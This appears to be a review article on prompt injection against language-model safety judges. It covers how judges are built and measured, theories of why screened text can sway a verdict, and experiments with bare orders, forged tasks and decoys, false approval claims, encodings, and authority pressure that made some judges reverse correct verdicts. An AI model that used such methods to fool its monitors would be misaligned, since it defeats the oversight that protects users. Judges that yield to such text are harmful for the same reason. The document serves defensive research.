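# Prompt injection against language-model judges that screen responses

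## How language-model judges screen text and how an attacker reaches them

A language-model judge is a large language model (a program trained to predict how a text continues) that a developer uses to give a verdict on other text. Judges grade essays, rank chatbot answers and review computer code. In safety screening, the verdict is usually "safe" or "unsafe", and software lets a text through only if the judge clears it.

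Prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input as data but that the model treats as part of its instructions or task. In an attack on a judge, the injected text sits inside the text under review, like a note to the examiner that a student slips into an essay. The writer of the reviewed text often has the most to gain from a wrong verdict.

### Where the judge sits

A typical screened system has a generator, the model that answers the user, with a judge before it, after it, or both. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the arrangement with both judges as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). The inner filter checks the user's prompt P. If the prompt passes, the generator responds, and the outer filter checks the response before the user sees it. *Guardrail Types*, a page in the documentation for NVIDIA's screening toolkit, also lists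 checks on retrieved documents and on calls to outside tools, though input and output checks are the most common.

The two common checks, one on the user's input and one on the chatbot's response, catch different problems. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's judge of that name, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. An input check alone would miss the problem because only the answer is harmful. The judge can be a second copy of the model that generated the response, an idea that goes back to *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023).

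To save money, some systems run a slower, more careful judge on only part of the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that flag content in a sensitive domain such as biology, and a slower model that reviews the flagged content by reasoning about the policy. In some launches, this safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power. An attack that gets past the small classifiers never reaches the slower model.

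### From a text to a verdict

Inan and colleagues divide the judge's prompt into four parts: guidelines on what counts as unsafe, a statement of which side of the conversation to assess, the conversation itself, and the form that the answer must take. In more general terms these are a policy, a question, the screened text and an output format. The whole process fits in one line:

v = J(T(p, x))

Here x is the screened text, p is the policy together with its question, T is the template that pastes x and p into one prompt, J is the judge, and v is the verdict.

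Suppose a user asks how to clean a kettle, and the generator's answer, x, is to boil white vinegar and water in it and leave the mixture for an hour. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library*, a collection of ready-made checks, offers a short template for screening responses. The template contains a label for the model's output, a slot for that output, the question "Is this output illegal, unethical, or harmful to any person?" and a request for yes or no. The question serves as the whole policy. T inserts the kettle answer into the slot and passes the result to the judge as a single string. The judge predicts the next word, which should be "No", and the surrounding software translates "No" into v = safe and releases the answer. A longer template on the same page lists specific conditions, such as that the response be polite and contain no personal information. It also includes the user's request, which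 gives an attacker a second slot to write in.

The developer's code has an exact record of where x begins and ends, but J receives only the finished string. In the short template, the label before the slot is made of ordinary characters that x could also contain. Some formats have a firmer boundary. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard keeps the policy in the system role, a part of the prompt that the developer controls and the screened text cannot enter. Even there, one model processes the policy and the screened text, and its verdict depends on both.

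*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, defines judges broadly, including those that compare two texts or rank many. Safety screening is the simplest case in its scheme because the judge reads one text and gives an absolute verdict.

### Kinds of judge

Developers can create J by writing instructions for a general-purpose chat model. The result is a chat-model judge. In OpenAI's *Custom Prompt Check*, for example, the developer picks a model, describes in plain words what counts as a violation, and sets the confidence at which the check should trigger (0.7 in the documentation's example). Developers can change such a judge in minutes. NVIDIA cautions that its own chat-model judge depends strongly on how well the model follows the instructions in the prompt.

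The alternative is a guard model, a judge that developers train to classify content as safe or unsafe. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues collected 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by Meta's in-house testers, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three-quarters of them. Older safety classifiers learned only from labelled examples and, as OpenAI points out, were never given the policy itself. Many newer guard models take a policy in their prompt. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven guard models, including the paper's own, and counts five that let a developer rewrite the policy at the time of use.

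Judges also differ in what they return. Three of those eleven guard models give a score and the other eight give a label, in two cases with reasoning attached. Shieldstral's score shows how a language model produces a number at all. The prompt asks a yes/no question about whether the content is harmful and then gives the content itself, after which the model assigns a raw value z to each possible next word. The software keeps only the values for "yes" and "no" and computes

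s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

and flags the text if s reaches a threshold τ, here 0.5. With z_yes = 1 and z_no = 3, s comes to about 0.12 and the text passes. Only the gap between the two values matters, so an attacker facing a threshold of 0.5 needs just enough influence to push "no" above "yes". The formula also ignores every other word, and so it yields a respectable-looking score even when the model's likeliest continuation is neither answer.

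Developers can lower the threshold τ to catch more harmful text, but this also raises more false alarms. They can't make this adjustment with a judge that returns only a label. The difference is partly one of access, since Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", but anyone running it can use the probability of that first word as a score. An attacker who can see scores can tell whether a small edit helped even if the verdict stays the same, which isn't possible with labels alone.

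### How an attacker's words arrive

Kanwat makes the usual assumption that the attacker can influence only the screened text, not the judge's weights, policy, template or threshold. How much of that text the attacker controls depends on how they reach the judge.

The user's request is the most direct route to the judge. The attacker controls every character of it and can retry for as long as the service allows. But the same request then goes to the generator, so any text added to influence the judge must not interfere with what the generator needs to read.

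Responses are harder for an attacker to reach because the generator writes them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do it. The attacker may run a malicious model, such as a commercial one fine-tuned through its maker's own service, which gives them almost complete control of the output. Or the attacker may send an ordinary generator a request that induces it to add text aimed at the judge. Eiras and colleagues thought the second method was highly likely to work on at least some models and wrote that nobody had studied it before, but they did not test it. In their experiments, they attached the added text to ready-made responses. These experiments measure how the judge behaves when it reads the added text, but not how often an attacker could get that text into a response.

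To reach a judge through a retrieved document or a tool result, the attacker writes a web page, an email or a file and waits for a system to pick it up. The attacker chooses the document's wording but does not control the user's question or which passage the system selects, and the user may have no part in the attack. The stakes can be higher here than in a chat window because, as Kanwat notes, when a judge clears a text in an agent (a system in which a model takes actions through tools), the action that the text describes may run without further review.

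A submitted document reaches the judge without passing through a generator. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) studies this case with student answers that a language model grades. The student writes all the text the judge reads and needs only to influence the mark. Attacks on job applications and papers sent for review would work the same way wherever a model reads them first.

Attackers also vary in what they write. They may give the judge an order or falsely claim that someone has already approved the text. They may use a wrapper, which is fixed text added before or after a response without changing the response itself. They may also forge a task by imitating the judge's own question and document fields and supplying a harmless passage, the decoy, for the judge to grade instead. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the judge. Kanwat tested attackers who knew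 the exact wording of the judge's question and attackers who had to guess it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense it must beat is called an adaptive attack, and it tests a defense harder than a fixed attack does.

### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak gets the generator to produce something that its training should have led it to refuse, while an injection against the judge tries to change the judge's verdict. One message can carry both, but either can succeed without the other. If a system screens both requests and responses, the attacker needs the input judge to clear the request q, the generator to produce a harmful response y, and the output judge to clear y.

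Xin and colleagues tested jailbreaks that weren't designed to fool a judge. One that adapts its prompt to the target model drew harmful output from Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 99% of harmful goals. When Llama Guard screened both prompts and responses, the share that passed both checks rounded to zero. At least one of the filters they tested could detect nearly every jailbreak technique in the study. So a jailbreaker facing a competent judge also has to fool it, unless the judge happens to miss the harm on its own. An injection without a jailbreak also fails, because the target model refuses and the output judge would have cleared that refusal anyway.

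Multiplying the failure rates of the input judge, the generator and the output judge gives the attacker's success rate only if the failures are independent, and they may not be. For example, if the input judge fails half the time, the generator 80% of the time and the output judge half the time, the multiplied rate is 20%. If the failures are correlated, so that the judge misses harm more often when the generator has also failed, the true rate is higher.

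### Measuring a judge and an attack

In an invented example, a judge screens 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, first unchanged and then with the same text added to each.

| Texts | Flagged as they are | Cleared as they are | Flagged with added text | Cleared with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 harmless | 10 | 90 | 12 | 88 |

The first two columns of counts describe the judge without an attack:

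- The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the judge calls safe: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it calls unsafe: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags: 80%, always the complement of the false negative rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: 80 of 90, or 89%.

Precision depends heavily on the share of texts that are harmful. If only one text in a hundred were harmful, the same judge would flag 80 harmful texts and 990 harmless ones in every 10,000, and its precision would fall to about 7%.

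This example assumes that the attack doesn't change the judge's verdicts on the 20 harmful texts it had missed or the 10 harmless texts it had wrongly flagged. The bypass rate is the share of harmful texts flagged without the attack that the judge clears under attack. The judge now clears 60 of those 80 texts, so the bypass rate is 75%. The flip rate is the share of texts the judge first got right whose verdicts change in either direction. Of those 170 texts, 62 changed (60 harmful ones now cleared and 2 harmless ones now flagged), so the flip rate is 36%. The judge now misses 80 of the 100 harmful texts, so the false negative rate under attack is 80%.

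Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. It is the loosest of these terms because each study defines that goal for itself. Xin and colleagues count a success when the generator's output is harmful, whatever the filters do, and report separately how often an attempt passes both filters. These two rates can differ widely. One jailbreak that disguises requests as programming tasks had a success rate of 38% on Llama 3.1 8B, but 76% of attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter on both input and output, so at least half of the attempts that passed produced no harmful output. The meaning of "flip" also varies between studies. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tests biosecurity screening for AI agents, counts only changes from "refuse" to "allow", so its flips are all bypasses in the sense above.

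A bypass rate leaves out the harmful texts that a judge misses even without an attack. Kanwat gave several guard models 600 harmful texts each, with no attack. The 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, flagged 168 of them and missed the other 72%. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 536 and missed 10.7%, but it also flagged 27.8% of harmless texts, compared with ShieldGemma's 2.8%. An attack with a 50% bypass rate would get 84 more harmful texts past ShieldGemma and 268 more past Qwen3Guard, but ShieldGemma would still miss more in total, 516 compared with 332.

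Even without an attack, a judge sometimes changes its verdict when it is run again on the same input. The noise floor is how often this happens. If the noise floor is 3%, a flip rate of 4% under attack is weak evidence that the added words had any effect.

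## Theories of why the text under review can change the verdict

### One string with no enforced border

A judge J computes its verdict, v = J(T(p, x)), from the whole string that the template T builds from the policy p and the screened text x. If an attacker adds a sentence a to x, J computes a new verdict from T(p, x + a), and nothing in the computation guarantees that it will match the first.

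Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. If a website pastes a visitor's name into a database command, the visitor can type part of a command instead of a name. Parameterized queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the name separately, so the database engine never treats the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens so far, and developers can only use training and labels to add a distinction between instructions and data on top of this. In one of the article's examples, a recruiter's system uses a model as a judge to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden instruction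 to approve the candidate.

Judges are in a harder position than most models that read untrusted text. An email assistant could ignore every command in an email and still summarize it well, but a judge has to let the words of x affect the verdict, because its job is to assess x. The single-stream argument therefore proves little on its own, since every text classifier, including the oldest spam filters, computes its verdict from the text. A theory of attacks also has to separate the influence x should have on the verdict from any influence it shouldn't have.

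### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, draw that line with a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control. If two untrusted texts have the same meaning for the task, the model must make the same control decisions about both. Their control decisions include refusals and permissions to use tools. They don't list a judge's verdict, but it does much the same work, and for a judge the property becomes

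x ≡ x′ ⟹ J(T(p, x)) = J(T(p, x′))

where ≡ means "has the same task-relevant meaning as". A harmful request should get the same verdict in plain English, in a simple code, or with a meaningless string on the end.

The argument that no model of the usual design can guarantee this starts with the origin of each token. The word "should" has the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) whether it comes from the policy or from the attacker. Later layers add context, which may help to tell the two sources apart. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for telling them apart is

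P = ½(1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At TV = 0.9, even an ideal detector gets the origin wrong 5% of the time.

Attention combines information from different positions in the string. At the position where the model forms its answer, attention takes a weighted sum over the earlier positions. Untrusted content enters the decision unless the weights on its positions are all zero, and a judge with zero weights there couldn't read the text it was supposed to assess. Training covers only a finite number of the endless ways to write the same request, so correct verdicts on those don't guarantee correct verdicts on the rest.

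Pant and colleagues restrict the result to models that process instructions and data through shared representations, have no tamper-proof marker of origin, and make the decision inside that shared process. They also assume that trusted and untrusted text still overlap once context is added. The main theorem doesn't use their other two assumptions, which are that the model's weights don't happen to cancel every disturbance from untrusted text and that its decisions respond to such disturbances. Those two only link a change inside the model to a change in behavior.

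To support the overlap assumption, they compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B on system prompts and on user messages. The gap between the two, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 by layer 31. So the model separates the two kinds of text to some degree. But this measure isn't total variation, and system prompts also differ from user messages in subject matter, so we can't infer from these figures how low the error P could go.

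The theorem depends heavily on the word "guarantee". Its training step shows that good results on known inputs leave other inputs unchecked, but not that any of those inputs fails. A judge that flags everything would satisfy the property perfectly, though it would be useless. Pant and colleagues say that they rule out only perfect prevention and that imperfect defenses remain worthwhile. They tested five kinds of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused every time, and only the length and wording of their replies changed. For actual reversals, they rely on earlier work in which a program searched for meaningless suffixes that turn refusals into compliance.

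The theorem also fits some attacks better than others. In its narrowest sense, "same meaning" covers codes, lookalike characters and meaningless additions. An injected order has a meaning, so the theorem covers it only if the order is irrelevant to the task. An order to answer "safe" seems to qualify, because it carries no information about whether the rest of the text is harmful. A sentence explaining that a request is meant for a fraud-awareness course is a less clear case, since it might be a good reason to change the verdict.

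The theorem doesn't cover some designs, such as those with separate encoders for instructions and data. Pant and colleagues also exempt *ASIDE* (2025), which applies a fixed rotation to a token's usual embedding when the token arrives as data. The attacker can't forge this mark because the surrounding software assigns it, so it could help a judge tell an order in x from an order in p. But the judge would still have to read x, and the point about finite training would still apply to how it reads, so it could misjudge x even if it knew exactly which words were under review.

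Two other impossibility results start from different premises. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that rewriting prompts before the model reads them can't make every output strictly safe if the rewriting is continuous (similar prompts stay similar) and preserves the model's usefulness. The proof doesn't cover changes to training or architecture, or defenses that give up some usefulness, so it has little direct bearing on a judge that simply blocks text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) deals with computability. If a model can produce any string, an exact guard exists only when some procedure can always decide correctly whether a string is forbidden. This limit also applies when the guard is a language model, and it holds even without an attacker. None of the three results gives a failure rate, so they don't distinguish a judge that fails once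 in a billion texts from one that fails on half of them.

### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) is the most developed candidate for an account that predicts rates. Chat models receive text under role tags, which mark it as coming from the system, the user, a tool, or the model's own reasoning or earlier answers. The tags are meant to determine how much authority the text has. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer the role largely from how the text sounds, so they give a command in a web page a user's authority if it sounds like something a user would write.

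They tested this with role probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state at each token and estimate which role the model assigns to it. Training such a probe on ordinary conversations would be misleading because text tagged as reasoning also sounds like reasoning. So they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, which meant the probes could learn only from the tags.

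In a short conversation about gardening, the probes assigned the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user text. In a larger test on four models, they assigned text written by users a 76–88% probability of being user text even when it was tagged as tool output.

An attack based on this finding adds forged reasoning, written in the target model's style, to a harmful request. It succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all the same requests without it. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), which suggests that the attack didn't depend on the quality of the argument. When another model rephrased the forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

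The probes could also predict which attempts would work before the model generated any tokens. Ye and colleagues ranked 626 attempts by how strongly the forged text registered as reasoning, and success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. They found a similar pattern in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, which all used the same command with different framing. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the probes' estimated probability that the command was user text increased.

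Other work suggests that this is part of the explanation. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models corrected an identical claim at different rates depending on which role it appeared in. Part of the difference came from putting any boundary around the claim, and part came from the role tag itself. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could tell from a model's internal state if a command was an instruction to carry out or data to process. The study reversed the link between role and quotation marks from training to testing, so that a probe relying on the quotation marks would fail. The probes still scored about 0.92 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen instruction scores above a randomly chosen piece of data (0.5 is guessing).

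In Yu and colleagues' tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the part of the internal state along this role direction never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed 82–98% of choices at layers 18 to 22. A model can therefore encode that a command is only data well before this affects what it does, which complicates the claim that injection is a failure of perception. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite a related result by Dong and colleagues, who found that in 47% of 634 turns where a probe had detected an injection, the model explicitly recognized the risk and still took no defensive action.

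Gupta and Tembey adapted five such detectors to two newer models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Their version of the role probe separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks, so role confusion does go along with success. But a detector that measures how far attention has moved away from the original instruction was better at identifying successful attacks, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.89.

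Ye and colleagues studied chat models and agents, so applying their account to judges is an inference. The closest match to those systems is a judge such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which keeps the policy in the system role and reasons before answering. Shieldstral receives its question and the document in the same user message, so there is no role boundary between them for a forged style to override, though the model might still confuse one field with another. The probe experiments also used models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, while many guard models have fewer than 10 billion.

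### Four ways to a wrong verdict

"The judge was injected" can describe several failures. The judge may obey an order in the screened text, as in David C's example of the CV. It may follow its real instructions but grade a different text, which is how Kanwat explains the success of forged tasks against some guard models. It may grade the right text, but the surrounding words may sway its verdict, as a page of pleasant chat might sway a spam filter. Or the attacker may disguise the harmful text with odd spellings or codes so that the judge no longer recognizes the harm.

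These explanations make different predictions:

| What goes wrong | What should change the verdict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge obeys an order | An order on its own clears harmful text, and the opposite order gets harmless text flagged | The order alone does nothing |
| The judge grades another text | The verdict follows the decoy: a harmless one clears the request and a harmful one gets it flagged | Harmful and harmless decoys work equally well |
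| Surrounding words sway the judge | Text with no order and no forged task moves the score, and borderline cases flip first | Only orders or complete forged tasks have any effect |
| The judge misreads altered tokens | Restoring the normal spelling or language restores the verdict | The verdict stays wrong after the text is restored |

Role confusion mainly explains why a judge obeys orders in the text it is reviewing. It may also explain why a judge grades decoys, if forged fields pass for the developer's own. It predicts that an order will work better when it sounds like the developer. It does little to explain why a paragraph of harmless chat can sway a judge.

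A single successful attack rarely shows which failure occurred, because a forged task adds length, comes last in the prompt and often contains an order as well as a decoy. To isolate the decoy's effect, an experimenter has to swap a harmless decoy for a harmful one and keep everything else fixed. Filler of the same length tests whether the extra words matter by themselves. A false statement that someone has approved the text is harder to classify, because the judge might defer to it as an authority or count it as evidence about the content. Examining the model's internal states hasn't settled the question either. Kanwat replaced the internal states at the forged labels in Shieldstral and the verdict barely changed, but those labels were the same in both versions of the input, so the test couldn't show which document the guard was grading.

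An automated search tries thousands of strings and keeps whatever works. Those strings may work for any of the four reasons above, so automated search isn't a fifth kind of failure. Framing raises a different difficulty because the added words can change which verdict is right. If they turn a request for instructions into a question about motives, a judge that clears it may be correct.

Altered tokens are the easiest case to isolate because the attacker doesn't need to add any text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, translated 100 harmful requests into Chinese and sent them to six judges. Each judge cleared 8–14% of the requests it had flagged in English. Five were chat-model judges with noise floors of 4.0–8.6%, so some of these bypasses may be noise. The sixth was Jev, a commercial judge with a noise floor of 1%. Jev cleared 10% of the requests it had flagged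 when they were rewritten in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but none when they were rewritten with lookalike characters. The effect seems to depend on the type of alteration, as one would expect if the judge is failing to recognize words.

### Must a judge inherit the weakness of its model?

If a chat model follows orders hidden in a web page, it is natural to think that the same model will follow orders hidden in a text it is judging. The security company HiddenLayer has argued this about judges built on the same kind of model as the generator. As a general rule, the claim needs several premises beyond the single stream of text:

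- The judge keeps whatever made the original model injectable, even after further training.
- The weakness carries over between tasks, so that a model that can be made to add a word to a summary can also be made to change a verdict.
- The attacker can place text in the judge's prompt much as they could in the original model's.
- The output that the attacker wants is one that the judge can produce.

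The last premise nearly always holds, since every judge must be able to answer "safe". The other premises have to be tested empirically. "Injectable" also needs a definition. If it means that some text produces a wrong verdict, almost any judge is injectable, whatever model it came from. If it means that an attacker can change verdicts at a useful rate, we have to measure that rate to know whether a judge qualifies.

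If the software reads only the judge's probabilities of "yes" and "no", a hijacked judge can't write an email or leak a document. But an injection only has to shift probability from one answer to the other to get a response past the judge, so this narrow output format offers much less protection against bypasses.

Jev is a useful test because it writes no text. The developer sets the questions in advance, and Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer. Li and colleagues gave it the same attacks as five chat-model judges and two purpose-built classifiers. On harmful chat requests, eight forgeries of approval fields and earlier verdicts cleared none of the requests that Jev had flagged, though some cleared up to 9% on GPT-6 Astra. On phishing emails, forgeries of the same kinds cleared 19–29% of what Jev had flagged. The strongest cleared 29% on Jev, 33% on GPT-6 Astra and only 8–11%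 on three GLM models, which write out their answers. So the output format doesn't explain the ranking. Jev also differs from the chat models in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate what protected it on chat requests.

Training can address the first premise more directly. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) proposed Jatmo, which fine-tunes a base model on inputs and outputs for a single task. The hope is that, because the base model was never trained to follow instructions, the resulting model will treat everything it reads as data. In their tests, the best attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time.

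Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested the idea harder, with an automated attack that varies its prompts. They used the method to train three small base models to summarize product reviews, and the attacks succeeded 10%, 11% and 25% of the time. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model that they fine-tuned on the same summaries, the attacks succeeded every time. Narrow training by itself evidently didn't remove the chat model's habit of following instructions, whereas starting from a model without that habit helped a great deal. Suri and McCrae attribute the small models' remaining vulnerability to the instructions and tutorials in the web text that base models are trained on. The small models also wrote much worse summaries than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they may have resisted some attacks only because they couldn't carry out the injected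 instructions. These results are for summarizers, but if they carry over to judges, a guard model trained from a base model should follow fewer injected instructions than one trained from a chat model.

A judge with no tendency to follow instructions could still grade a decoy, be swayed by nearby words or misread a code. Llama Guard 3 is trained for classification and returns only a label. When Li and colleagues added one sentence to each phishing email describing it as a training example, Llama Guard 3 cleared 62% of the emails it had previously flagged. The sentence gave no order, so a model with no tendency to obey could have made the same mistake. The same sentence had no effect on Jev, and a similar statement made Prompt Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect injections, flag more of the emails. Llama Guard 3 had caught only 52% of the phishing emails before the sentence was added,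 so it may be harder to sway on the kinds of harm it was trained to find.

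## Experiments with written orders and false claims of approval

If a judge can go wrong by obeying the text it is screening, the simplest test is to write an order into that text and change nothing else. Experimenters have also tried false claims, which makes three main kinds of handwritten text:

- A bare order tells the judge what to answer, or what to disregard, without giving a reason.
- An authority claim says that someone entitled to decide has given permission, or that the writer has some special status.
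- A forged verdict imitates the result of an earlier check, for example with a data field that labels the content safe.

Some texts belong to two of these kinds. For example, a note saying that a safety team reviewed a message and found it harmless is both an authority claim and a forged verdict.

### Bare orders

Kanwat took 75 harmful requests that Shieldstral flagged with high confidence and added one sentence telling the guard to disregard the section above. Shieldstral still flagged all 75, and did so again when Kanwat labelled the sentence as a note or put it in a forged copy of the developer's instruction field. Zero bypasses in 75 requests is compatible with a true bypass rate of up to 5%. The order was a control for Kanwat's main attack, a forged task with a harmless decoy. That attack got all 75 requests past Shieldstral without the order and 69 with it.

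Kanwat then tried several versions of the order on five guard models, using a wider range of harmful texts, and reported the most successful version for each guard. With the order added, Qwen3Guard cleared 0.7% of the texts it had flagged before. The rate was 2.9% for Llama Guard 3, 6.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard, 7.0% for Shieldstral and 20.2% for ShieldGemma. Only ShieldGemma exceeded the limit that Kanwat had predicted for every guard, and its rate was twice that limit.

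ShieldGemma may not have been following the injected instructions. Forged tasks got past it about as often with a harmful decoy (84.3%) as with a harmless one (83.3%), so added text seems to disturb this guard almost regardless of its content. Harmless filler cleared 41.2% of flagged texts on Llama Guard 3 and 4.7% on Qwen3Guard, more than an order did on either guard, though the filler was also longer than the order, at least on Qwen3Guard.

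The low rates may be partly due to the wording of the order. Kanwat's standard sentence told the guard what to ignore but didn't say what to answer. In a separate test on gpt-oss-safeguard, an order to output the label for "safe" cleared 6 of 30 requests (20%), while a plain assertion that the content was safe cleared none. With so few requests, the true rate for the order could be anywhere from 10% to 37%. Still, an order that names the judge's output may well work better than one that doesn't, and Kanwat didn't report results for that version on the other guards.

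Chat-model judges also resist bare orders when screening for safety. Li and colleagues gave five of them, along with Jev, the same 100 harmful requests with handwritten additions. One addition was a note asking the classifier to answer "no" to every safety question. Another, which told the judge to ignore its question and supplied the answer, got no requests past any of the six judges. Across all the orders and simple excuses in this part of the study, the highest bypass rate was 1% on Jev and 6% on the chat models.

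The policy in that experiment may have helped, because one of its questions is whether the message tries to make an assistant ignore or override its instructions. A judge could reasonably count an order to ignore its question as a violation, which would give it another reason to flag the text. The result may not carry over to a policy that covers only violence, for example.

The high success rates for bare orders come from tests of judges that rate quality. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested five chat models on four tasks, none of which involved safety: predicting which answer people would prefer, assessing answers to search queries, comparing chatbot answers, and reviewing code. They used 50 prompts for each combination of model, task and attack, and counted an attack as successful when the score moved by at least two points or the judge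 changed its choice between two answers.

They wrote three attacks by hand. The simplest was a bare order to ignore the instructions and give the top score. The second put a string of long, rare words before the order, an idea they took from the winning entry in a Kaggle competition in which people wrote essays to make judges disagree. The third began with relevant-sounding context, broke the pattern of the text, and then gave the order. The success rates, averaged over the four tasks, were:

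| Judge | Bare order | Rare words, then order | Context and break, then order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% |

The rare words made the order less effective on every judge. The added context raised the success rate by 9 or 10 points on three judges, made no real difference on Gemma 3 4B, and lowered it by 12 points on Llama. In the thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, which reports the same rates, Maloyan (2026) calls the bare order an "instruction attack" and the other two "content attacks", meaning they shift the verdict without relying on the command. But both also contain a command, so these results can't show how well the surrounding content works by itself.

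The table is not a reliable guide to a dishonest submitter's chance of success. Maloyan and Namiot also tested an attacker who can edit the judge's own template, which is a much stronger position than writing the text under review. Averaged over all models and tasks, a bare order succeeded 42.3% of the time in submitted text and 58.7% in the template. The bare-order column above averages 49.3%, so the table appears to mix the two. The precision is also doubtful. With 200 yes-or-no outcomes, rates can only move in steps of half a percentage point, yet most of the reported rates, such as 60.1%, fall between those steps, though they could be averages of resampled data. The thesis widens the margins of error from about 4 points to about 7, the size expected from 200 trials.

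The paper also reports that orders transfer well between open models. An order that had worked on one open judge worked on another 62.6% of the time. But the same order succeeded on open judges 61.4% of the time overall, so knowing that it had fooled one judge on a given prompt barely helped an attacker predict whether it would fool another.

A month later, two of the same researchers and a third reported a much lower success rate. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, asked two small chat models to choose the better of two answers, and added a handwritten appeal to one answer telling the judge to pick it. This changed the choice only 5.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 5.4% on Falcon3-3B. Random text of the same length changed it 1.2% and 1.5% of the time, so the order itself accounted for about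 4 points. The earlier paper had found a 42.5% success rate for bare orders on a task drawn from the same family of chatbot comparisons, but it reported no random-text control. Differences in judges, prompts, wording and definitions of success could contribute to the gap. The two results are too far apart to support a general conclusion that chat-model judges obey written orders, even when they are judging quality.

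### Claims of authority and permission

An authority claim gives the judge a reason to be lenient without telling it what to answer. Among other excuses, Li and colleagues tested a statement that the writer was a licensed security researcher with ethical approval. With this statement added, GPT-6 Astra cleared 6% of the harmful requests it had flagged, or about five requests. Li and colleagues call this a small but real effect because its confidence interval excludes zero. But GPT-6 Astra's noise floor on the moderation texts was 7.5%. That figure isn't directly comparable with a bypass rate, because it counts changes in every direction, including on harmless texts. Even so, an interval that excludes zero is weak evidence of a real effect when the judge is this variable.

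Li and colleagues tested a sentence claiming that a safety team had reviewed and approved the content. They moved it from the screened text to the field that holds the developer's own instructions, which an attacker normally couldn't do. There, the sentence got no requests past Jev and at most 7% past the chat models. It had barely worked in the screened text, so the experiment doesn't show how much position matters in general. It does suggest that this claim failed for some reason other than the judge recognizing it as untrusted data.

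Using phishing emails, Li and colleagues compared claims of authority with other kinds of claim. A fake system message and a field claiming administrator approval cleared only 3–5% of the emails that Jev had flagged. Fields that stated a result cleared more, as described below.

Claims of permission have more effect on other judges. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues report that a false statement that harmful text was for an accredited university course led Llama Guard 4 to clear 12.3% of the responses it had correctly flagged. The same statement had no measurable effect on gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), an unsupported claim of authorization raised nine open models' average approval rate for harmful items on one safety benchmark from 15.6% to 29.8%.

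The largest effect of authority appeared in an experiment where the claim of authority also included a verdict. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six chat models reviewed harmful items, and each then received a message from a supposed senior authority saying that an item it had correctly called unsafe was safe. Qwen2.5-7B reversed 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B reversed 75.8%. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-32B each reversed about a third, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B reversed none. When fellow reviewers, rather than an authority, pushed for "safe", the models adopted that verdict only 16.8% of the time overall.

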